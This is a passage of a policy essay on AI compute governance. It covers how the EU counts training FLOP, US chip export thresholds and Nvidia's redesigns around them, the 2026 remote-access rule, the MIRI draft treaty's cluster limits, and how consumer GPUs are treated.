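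Synthetic data is training material produced by another model. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate it toward the new model's total, including computation spent on data that the developer discards. Suppose a 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion as part of the 15 trillion used to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so generating the data took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training took another 6.3 × 10^24, which brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

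If the developer makes the synthetic data public, the Commission no longer counts it, because other developers might not be able to tell it from ordinary public text. The total drops back to 6.3 × 10^24, although the model is the same.

Distillation leaves a larger gap. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" and gets much of its ability from the teacher's training, but the arithmetic used in that training doesn't count towards the student's total. The teacher might have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the EU's lower threshold. The Commission includes the arithmetic used for any private data the teacher generates, but only in the cumulative count. There are good reasons to exclude the teacher's own training, since a company may not know what went into a teacher it rents.

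Merging models by averaging their weights takes almost no computation, so the Commission adds up the training totals of the original models. Merging two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. The guidelines don't address models with a shared ancestor, which developers often merge. For two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, the total would be a little over 6.3 × 10^24 if the original training counted once and 1.26 × 10^25 if it counted twice. Counting it once seems more sensible, since the developer did that training only once.

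An abandoned run doesn't count toward the EU total if people learned from it but the final model inherited nothing. If a developer stops a run after 4 × 10^24 FLOP because it is going badly, starts again from scratch, and finishes with another 8 × 10^24, the EU total is 8 × 10^24, even though the project used 1.2 × 10^25. If the developer instead resumes from a copy saved at 3 × 10^24, the computation up to that point would presumably count, because its results are still in the parameters.

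The Commission also excludes from its count safety testing, the training of auxiliary models that score outputs, and steps that a computer repeats to save memory. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model repeated the whole forward pass, the chips would perform 8.4 × 10^24 operations, but the official total would still be 6.3 × 10^24. An inspector working from chip records would have to allow for the difference.

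Erben and colleagues warn that any definition gives developers a reason to design training around it. Publishing synthetic data and relying more on distillation are two obvious ways to do that under the EU's rules. Developers also do both for ordinary commercial reasons, so officials would struggle to prove that a developer had done so to stay under the threshold.

### Whether FLOP is a good proxy

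Critics argue that FLOP is only loosely related to what a model can do. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that by relying on a single quantity, the AI Act departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law shouldn't favour one technical approach over another. Erben and colleagues, who support thresholds, accept that training compute is a poor guide to particular skills. This matters if regulators are worried about a specific skill, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

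Training compute is only loosely related to test scores. When developers keep a model's training details secret, Epoch AI's researchers estimate its training compute from its test scores. They tested this method on models whose compute was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. DeepSeek-V2, which took about 10^24 FLOP to train, scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24. A tenfold difference in compute therefore probably reflects a difference in capability, at least between models of similar age. The difference between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP indicates almost nothing about capability, although the law has to treat those two models differently.

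The training total excludes computing done when a model is used. A 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 500 tokens performs about 7 × 10^13 FLOP. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it performs about forty times as much and may solve problems that it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total doesn't change. Erben and colleagues list this as one reason the link between pre-training and capability has weakened. Some of the reasoning is counted when developers use it as training data for the next model.

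Efficient models can also stay below a compute threshold that less capable models reach. DeepSeek-R1 is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and so is gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI that Scher and colleagues estimate took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Inflection-2, a much less capable language model from 2023, took 10^25 FLOP by its developer's account, which puts it right at the threshold. Image generators show the same problem. Epoch AI found none that it believed had passed 10^25 FLOP, even among the most popular.

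Most defenders of thresholds accept these points. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends treating a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", followed by tests of the model. On this view, the number only has to identify the models worth examining. Erben and colleagues add that other measures do worse on the practical requirements, especially being available before a model is in use. They would set the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models and raise the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26, because they think the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

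France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold for a different reason, which is to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A higher threshold would make the filter more selective, but it would not address the case of DeepSeek-R1.

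The filter argument is convincing for models above the EU's threshold. If the threshold covers a harmless model, its developer can present evidence and get it released from the extra duties. A dangerous model below the threshold is harder to deal with. The Commission can designate it, but only after someone notices that it is dangerous, which the threshold was supposed to help with.

The argument supports a ban much less well, because exceeding the limit is itself the violation and testing the model afterwards is too late. Scher and colleagues deal with the imprecision by setting a low ceiling. A ceiling of 10^24 would have stopped both DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but it would also stop many models that nobody considers dangerous.

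### US federal policy in late 2026

The federal government has moved away from FLOP thresholds. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order, which had a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, when he took office in January 2025. The export control on model parameters, which used the same threshold, is also gone. In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order with no FLOP threshold, calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. As of early December 2026, the only FLOP thresholds in force in the United States therefore appear to be those in state laws.

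Leaving out a numerical threshold avoids the counting problems and lets officials ask about an efficient model that a threshold would miss. But a company planning a training run can't calculate in advance whether the government will want to see the result. That matters little as long as participation is voluntary. If Congress made it compulsory, companies would want a definition they could apply before spending the money, and legislators would probably consider FLOP again.

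## Controlling AI chips and clusters

The US government has dropped FLOP thresholds for training runs, but it still sets numerical limits on the chips that companies can sell abroad. A training run ends after a few weeks or months, but the chips remain, and each one has a manufacturer and a seller who can report where it went.

### Why chips are easier to track

Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC makes most AI chips with one family of manufacturing processes, which probably only two or three plants support. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore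 see most new AI chips before customers received them.

The price of AI chips also makes them easier to control. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. Few individuals spend that much on a computer, and a company that buys thousands of chips leaves records in invoices, loans and electricity contracts.

Finally, officials can list chips one by one. The MIRI draft would require each country to register its larger clusters within 120 days, giving the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial number of every AI chip. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, because an owner could otherwise report a working chip as broken and keep using it.

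Tracking is still incomplete, because China has its own growing chip industry and smugglers move American chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Finding chips after they disappear is much harder than counting them at the factory. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

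### Measuring one chip

The official formula for TPP, the measure of chip speed in American export controls, appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations. An H100 can perform 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989 trillion operations, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

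Multiplying by the bit length makes it harder to change the result by choosing a different number format. An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, but each 8-bit operation counts half as much, so its TPP hardly changes. BIS adopted this formula in 2023 because companies had been calculating the previous measure in different ways.

Buyers could get around a limit on TPP alone by combining many smaller data-centre chips. Suppose a rule covered only chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and a manufacturer cut the H100's design into four equal parts. Each part would have a TPP of 3,956 and fall outside the rule, but a customer could buy all four. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore added a second measure, performance density, to prevent this.

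Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimetres. The H100's processor covers about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 19.4. A quarter of an H100 has a quarter of the TPP and a quarter of the area, so its density is still 19.4. A manufacturer therefore can't get under a density limit by cutting up a chip unless the parts are also slower for their size.

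The current thresholds combine the two measures. A chip needs to meet only one row of the table.

| Group | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Sellers need a licence to send chips in the upper group to China and many other countries. For data-centre chips in the lower group, an exception can let sellers notify BIS in advance instead of getting a licence. BIS included the lower group because a well-funded developer could still use such chips to train large AI systems.

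The floor of 1,600 leaves a small gap, because a chip with a tenth of an H100's processing power would have a TPP of 1,582, which is too low for any row, whatever its density. To match H100s, a buyer would need ten times as many of these chips and far more links between them, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, which exempts many gaming cards. The exemption depends on a chip's intended purpose, so two chips with identical circuits could be treated differently because of how the maker advertises them.

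### How Nvidia designed around the limits

The first version of the controls, from October 2022, applied only to chips that were fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was selling the A800 in China. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* explains that the company had lowered the A100's link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and changed little or nothing else. Nvidia said customers couldn't reprogram the chip to exceed the limit.

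Nvidia then did the same to the H100. DatacenterDynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* reported that the H800 had about half the H100's link speed and that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it. The H800 was good enough for frontier work, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

The earlier rule was weak partly because it applied only to chips that exceeded two thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by staying below whichever one reduced performance less. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed test and used performance density instead, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The new rule also set several separate criteria, any one of which could make a chip subject to control.

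Nvidia responded with the H20, L20 and L2, three more chips for China. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry, described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

The second rule restricted Chinese customers much more than the first, because the H800 did arithmetic as fast as an H100, whereas the H20 has only 15% of an H100's TPP. Critics of the controls therefore go too far when they treat these chips as evidence that manufacturers will always get around a numerical limit. Designing a chip to fall just below a limit is also legal and to be expected. The problem with the second rule was that it limited arithmetic, while the H20's strength was its memory.

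### The January 2026 rule and memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read stored data. It matters most for inference. To produce one token for one user, a chip has to read nearly all of a typical model's parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes if each parameter has 8 bits. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can go through the whole model at most 48 times per second, which limits it to 48 tokens. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second and could produce 57, despite its much slower arithmetic. (Serving many users at once changes the comparison, because one reading of the parameters can then serve all of them.)

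In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the speed of the chip's memory and links. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set a general rule in January 2026. Officials consider applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. If the chip reaches either limit, they presume that the application should be denied.

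This rule loosened the controls, since BIS had previously presumed it would deny licences for these chips too. Its thresholds closely fit existing products. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second, just under both limits. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000.

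The drafters seem to have learned from the earlier redesigns. The bandwidth total includes all the ordinary working memory a chip can reach, wherever it sits, unless the connection already counts towards the chip's link speed, so a designer can't hide bandwidth by moving the memory. Applicants must also explain any changes to a chip model's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

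Another condition caps a seller's exports of a product to China at half the amount it has shipped to American customers, measured in TPP. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government soon used the same performance thresholds to raise tariffs on semiconductors. Reusing a definition saves work, but revising it later for security reasons could also change what importers pay.

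### What a chip factory can measure

A company that makes chips for others may not know how fast the finished product will be, but it knows the chip's area and how many transistors its process fits into each square millimetre. BIS uses these figures as a proxy for speed. The manufacturer must presume that any processor made with a sufficiently advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip, unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise.

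One such ground has been that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors in total. If a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a chip of 250 square millimetres has at most about 25 billion and passes, while one of 350 square millimetres can have 35 billion and doesn't pass. An H100 has 80 billion and a modern phone's main processor typically has around 20 billion, so the threshold separates the two reasonably well.

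The proxy became stricter in November 2026, when BIS stopped designers based in China and some other countries from using the two routes that relied on counting transistors. These designers now generally need approval themselves. ChinaTalk cites reports that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. According to ChinaTalk, BIS will probably approve most phone chips eventually, but it has become slow at processing licences. In the meantime, a rule aimed at data centres is also delaying phone chips.

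### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Controls on shipments don't stop someone in Beijing from using a chip in Malaysia over the internet. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad provide about a fifth of China's AI computing. For the large clusters needed to train the most advanced models, the share is about a third, or the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk cautions that these figures are illustrative.

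BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The rule that took effect on November 19 changes this. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies based in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of such companies count too. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, which have a TPP of 15,824 each. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems is exempt.

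The limit applies to the computing that the restricted customers receive, whatever the size of the data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 to a Chinese company without reaching the limit. Lawyers describe the count in slightly different ways. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing provided to "a" company, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to what "companies" receive. If a data centre rents 400 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, neither firm comes close to the limit alone, but their total of 12.7 million TPP exceeds it if officials add the two together.

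The threshold isn't low compared with the training limits in treaty proposals. At half their top speed on 16-bit numbers, 758 H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's ceiling, in about 31 days, and could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in a little over three months. WilmerHale nevertheless calls the threshold "notably low", and the withdrawn Biden-era rule let companies export more than twice as much computing power in a small order without a licence.

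**Linked data centers.** An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between two linked sites, because the rule adds up "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Katten lists balancing workloads and replicating data as kinds of sharing that count. This could be broad, since cloud companies routinely copy data between sites as a backup. For example, a Chinese customer might have 500 H100s in Malaysia training a model and 500 in Indonesia running a separate shopping assistant, with a nightly backup between them. The phrase "as a unified whole" suggests that the backup alone wouldn't link the two sites, but BIS may need to clarify this.

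The supplier must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a violation, so suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking.

The duty also extends beyond the direct customer. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers a customer outside the restricted countries that trains or supplies models for a Chinese company. If a start-up in Singapore rented 1,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Shenzhen, that would be a reason to apply for a licence. The chip supplier has to find out about the client, even though it may be two contracts away from the start-up.

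**Later changes of use.** Chips can come under the rule long after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Thailand buys 2,000 H100s for local banks and later rents 800 of them to a company in Beijing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the operator would then need authorization, although the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already provided this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

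Smaller arrangements may also be controlled. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips intended for companies based in China or the other listed countries. BIS now says this older requirement also applies when such a company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing. The requirement could therefore apply to a centre with only 100 H100s if it rented 60 of them to a single Chinese firm.

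The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote computing. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and a court might ask why the agency wanted a power it now says it already had. The government would probably answer that the rule still regulates the shipment and use of physical chips, which existing export law covers.

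ChinaTalk supports the rule but doubts that officials will enforce it fully. It finds that the wording doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. By the newsletter's estimate, each additional tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay the country's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by somewhat more than five months. People who want to keep an American lead may think this delay justifies the paperwork. A data-centre owner in Malaysia has good reason to disagree, because they have to investigate customers and may lose the largest.

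### The MIRI draft's covered chip cluster

The MIRI draft treaty sets a much lower limit and applies it to everyone. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s (a TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the chips). Countries would have to keep every such cluster in a declared facility open to inspection.

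A drafter copying these figures should check the units. Sixteen H100s perform 16 × 989 = 15,824 trillion operations per second, and one H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, where 16 is the number of bits. The numbers match only because the draft's limit also happens to be 16 chips.

A cluster can exceed the limit on memory while staying below the limit on speed. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. Nine H200s have 1,269 gigabytes and stay below the memory limit, while ten have 1,410 and exceed it. The H20 has 96 gigabytes, so the memory limit allows 13 of them, although it would take more than 100 to reach the limit on speed. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to train a model across many small clusters that each escape monitoring.

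Chips count together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- they are in the same place;
- the links between separate machines have a total capacity above 25 gigabits per second;
- they are networked to work on the same job.

A connection of 25 gigabits per second is faster than ordinary internet connections outside data centres, but very slow for training. After a training step, machines working on copies of a 70-billion-parameter model might need to exchange 140 gigabytes of gradients. At that speed the exchange takes about 45 seconds, compared with about a sixth of a second over the links inside an H100 server. Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often, which is why the draft also covers slowly connected chips that share a job.

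Counting all chips in one place is easy to check, but it could group together owners who have nothing to do with each other. The draft gives three servers of eight H100s in the same building as an example of a covered cluster. If ten start-ups in an office block each owned two H100s, the building would hold 20. The draft doesn't specify whether the landlord, the start-ups or nobody would be responsible. A test of common ownership would exempt the start-ups, but it would let a developer avoid the rule by spreading its chips among shell companies.

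Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others, so they measure a cluster's total capacity. This avoids the problem with BIS's marketing test, but the same problem arises in another article of the treaty, which requires officials to monitor the production of AI chips. A chip leaving a factory isn't yet part of a cluster, so officials can't use cluster capacity to classify it. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex and suggest that, for now, large amounts of HBM and specialized matrix circuits would identify one.

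*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests a lower limit. They would let people own up to eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without monitoring and make a ninth illegal. Manufacturers often sell H100s in servers of eight, so the book's limit would allow one such server, while the draft's would allow two.

| | November 2026 rule | MIRI draft |
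|---|---|---|
| What counts | Computing provided to restricted companies | All the hardware in a cluster, whoever uses it |
| Limit | 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s | 253,184 TPP, or 16 H100s; or 1,280 gigabytes of memory |
| When chips count together | Sites share resources and workloads as a whole | Same place, fast links or a shared job |
| Above the limit | Supplier needs a licence | Chips must be in a monitored facility |

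The MIRI limit is 47 times lower and much more intrusive for an ordinary owner. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely. The MIRI proposal describes this as not very onerous, since many companies already rent computing in the cloud. A hospital that keeps its own machines to protect patient privacy might disagree. If the United States government took the chips, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation.

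### Limits on electrical power

A rule could also limit the electricity that a building uses, rather than its chips. Power use is hard to hide, and the industry already describes data centres in megawatts. The EU's energy efficiency law of 2023 requires data centres to report their energy use if their installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts.

At 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, excluding cooling, each chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, so the EU's threshold is equivalent to about 400 H100s. The November rule's 760 chips would need just under a megawatt, and the MIRI draft's 16 would need 20 kilowatts, about as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars. Electricity use can help locate a large data centre, but not a cluster of 16 chips.

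Proposals in the United States for a moratorium on new data centres would also apply at this layer, although many supporters are concerned about electricity bills and water as well as AI. A drafter who wanted to stop construction of facilities above, say, 20 megawatts would have to define what that figure includes. Twenty megawatts is enough for 16,000 H100s if it covers only the computers, but about 13,000 if it also covers cooling and other overheads that add a fifth to the computers' power use. The drafter would also have to decide whether to count the grid connection, on-site gas turbines, or both, and whether two neighbouring buildings of 19 megawatts each are one facility.

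A limit on electrical power covers a bank's computers and a film archive as well as an AI cluster. It also weakens as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 draws about 1,000 watts and the H100 up to 700, but the B200 has more than twice the total processing performance (TPP), so it does about 60% more arithmetic for the same electricity. A data centre's owner could replace its H100s with B200s and gain that much computing without using more power or building anything. A moratorium on construction wouldn't apply to this upgrade, but the new chips would count in full towards a limit set in TPP.

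Supporters of a power limit can reply that it needs no cooperation from chipmakers and no access to anyone's software. Electricity companies already know which customers use 20 megawatts, but not whether those customers are training models.

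## Deciding how to treat consumer hardware

Limits measured in megawatts leave homes alone. Limits on chips are harder to keep out of them, because Nvidia and AMD put similar circuits into gaming cards and AI chips. A drafter has four main ways to treat hardware that companies sell to the public:

- exempt all of it, however fast it is;
- exempt it below some limit on speed;
- tax it, or cap the amount that manufacturers can sell;
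- require manufacturers to redesign it so that it handles AI badly.

US export controls apply a performance limit to gaming cards. Plan A would exempt consumer hardware at first and keep taxes, caps and redesigned chips as later options. The choice depends partly on whether the drafter wants to stop a company that fills a warehouse with gaming cards, a million volunteers who link their PCs, or one person who runs a downloaded model.

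### A hundred gaming cards

Nvidia's RTX 4090, its fastest gaming card from late 2022 until early 2025, has a TPP of 5,285, a third of an H100's. A hundred of these cards match about 33 H100s in raw speed. At their launch price of $1,599, they would cost about $160,000, compared with roughly $1 million for the H100s.

| | 100 RTX 4090s | 33 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 528,500 | 522,192 |
| Memory | 2,400 gigabytes, 24 on each card | 2,640 gigabytes, 80 on each chip |
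| Memory bandwidth | 100,800 gigabytes per second | 110,550 gigabytes per second |
| Fastest link from each chip | 64 gigabytes per second | 900 gigabytes per second |
| Power for the chips alone | 45 kilowatts | 23 kilowatts |

The memory totals are close, but each gaming card has less memory than an H100. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so it fits on two H100s but needs six RTX 4090s. Training takes several times as much memory. The more pieces a developer splits a model into, the more often the chips have to exchange results, and the H100's links carry about 14 times as much data per second as the RTX 4090's. Each exchange also starts with a short delay, called latency, which a faster link doesn't remove.

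TPP also overstates the gaming card's speed in training. An RTX 4090 reaches its top 16-bit speed only if it also adds up its results in 16 bits. When developers train a model, they usually add them up in 32 bits to keep rounding errors from building up, which halves the card's speed but not the H100's. For ordinary training, a hundred cards are therefore closer to 17 H100s, even before any losses from slow links between cards.

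*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much. Even at a tenth of the price, a card that trains a third as fast provides about three times as much training for each dollar spent on chips. Electricity, floor space and engineers' time reduce that advantage, but gaming cards may still be worthwhile for someone who can't legally buy data-centre chips such as H100s.

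A hundred gaming cards would use nearly all the power that a large American house can draw, so their owner is more likely to be a business than a hobbyist. But an ordinary business could exceed the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster, which is the speed of 16 H100s. A big internet café could have 48 RTX 4090s on one network, and together they are faster than that. The treaty's technical body would have to decide whether to exempt the café.

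### Training at home and over the internet

One RTX 4090 running at 40% of its peak training speed performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. It could train a billion-parameter language model on 20 billion tokens in three weeks. It would need nearly five years to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts under the MIRI draft. Repeating Llama 3 70B's training would take about 3,000 years, if the model fit on the card.

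Fine-tuning is much easier. Since 2023, a technique called QLoRA has let people fine-tune models with 33 billion parameters on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. It compresses the original parameters to 4 bits each, keeps them fixed, and trains a small set of additional ones. A rule that exempted consumer hardware would therefore exempt a lot of fine-tuning.

People can also pool their machines over the internet, but home connections are slow. For a model with 10 billion parameters, one full set of 16-bit gradients is 20 gigabytes. Uploading it at 50 megabits per second takes 53 minutes. Developers get around this partly by exchanging updates less often and compressing them.

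The largest decentralized training runs have grown quickly. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect completed in November 2024, was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, and took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly half the MIRI draft's ceiling but a thousandth of Grok-3's total. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, also puts the largest successful decentralized run at about 0.1% of frontier scale, and points out that it used AI chips in different places, not home computers.

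### Running models at home

Home machines do much better at inference than at training. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models a person could run on one top gaming graphics card matched the test scores of the leading models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models sometimes do better on tests than in real work, so the practical lag was probably longer.

People who want to run bigger open models need more memory. According to *The Inference Shift*, a newsletter essay, running the best open model in 2024 required a $55,000 server, while a $5,600 Mac Studio can run DeepSeek-V3 in 2026. A Mac Studio at that price has 256 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 336 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so the owner has to compress them further and accept some loss of quality. The model also dates from December 2024, which is old for the field.

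Fully exempting consumer hardware therefore gives up little control over the training of large models, but almost all control over the use of downloadable models. To address this, Plan A would stop large companies from training new models for public download after 2030, without searching for the copies people already have. Home computers would keep getting faster, but the models available for them would improve much more slowly.

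### Gaming cards under export controls

The American chip rules are the best test so far of exempting consumer hardware below a limit. Since October 2023 they have exempted a chip only if its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker hasn't "designed or marketed" it for data centres. The RTX 4090 is a gaming card, but the rules covered it because its TPP is 10% over the limit. This wasn't a complete ban, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) also let sellers of such cards use its advance-notice exception. Fast gaming cards are eligible for this exception because they aren't designed or marketed for data centres, so the marketing test still matters above the limit.

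Nvidia chose to sell slower cards in China instead.

| Card | Launched | TPP | Main change for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 5,285 | |
| RTX 4090 D | December 2023 | 4,707 | 11% fewer processing cores |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | |
| RTX 5090 D | January 2025 | 4,750 | Slower AI circuits, same number of graphics cores |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | August 2025 | 4,750 | 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, with a quarter less bandwidth |

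The rule barely affected most Chinese gamers, since Nvidia said the RTX 4090 D was only about 5% slower in games. It also did little to hinder a company stockpiling cards for AI, which could make up for the lower speed by buying 112 cards instead of 100. The limit restricts later cards more, because it stays at 4,800 TPP while Nvidia's fastest cards improve. The RTX 5090 D has 71% of the TPP of the card Americans can buy.

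IAPS reports signs that Chinese organizations use gaming cards for small and medium-sized AI jobs. Workshops have been adding memory to the cards or rebuilding them to fit into servers, and resellers have been hoarding them. In an IAPS simulation, a well-funded buyer in China could collect hundreds of thousands of cards by 2035, possibly millions. That would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly, but not to keep up with the frontier. The cards' combined computing power would be at most about a fifth of what IAPS expected from China's own AI chips.

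IAPS estimates that better enforcement could cut the number of gaming cards that reach China to about a third. China's demand for the cards depends mostly on whether it can make enough good chips itself. Gaming cards do weaken the export controls, but probably less than smuggled AI chips or rented data centres abroad.

The "designed or marketed" test also doesn't take into account how the buyer uses the card. Nvidia's software licence forbids using its gaming cards in data centres, but a Chinese workshop that has already opened up a card to add memory is unlikely to comply. IAPS still advised the government to keep the test for now, because it knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around. It recommended refusing the exception for any future gaming card that is very good at large AI jobs, and asked manufacturers to make gaming and data-centre chips more different.

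Products that fall between the two categories are also hard to classify. Nvidia's DGX Spark, on sale since late 2025, is a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory that the company markets to AI developers. It isn't a data-centre product and its TPP is only about 2,000, so it seems to pass both tests. Changing the wording from "data centres" to "AI" would make the Spark fail while a faster gaming card still passed. It would also tempt manufacturers to stop mentioning AI in their advertisements.

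### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

A rule could restrict only some uses of a card and leave its speed otherwise unchanged. Nvidia tried this in 2021, for commercial reasons. Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't find them in shops. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at half speed, while running games normally. The company extended the limit to several faster cards in May, and sold miners a separate line of cards that couldn't connect to a screen.

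The mining limiter failed. Some owners were mining at full speed within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, and by mid-2022 the limiter no longer slowed most of the affected cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants a gaming card that cannot train AI, because Nvidia had an easier task. It had to recognize one published algorithm that games never use, whereas training takes many forms and its basic operation is the same one that games use for upscaling. Nvidia also controlled both the chip and its official software, and had strong reasons to want the limit to work on the cards it sold.

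The precedent isn't conclusive, though. Nvidia added the limiter to chips it had already designed, and a miner who got around it broke no law. A government could require manufacturers to build a limit into the circuits from the start. It could also remove the need to detect what a program is doing by making the matrix circuits slower for every program, as Nvidia did with the RTX 5090 D.

### Plan A's trigger

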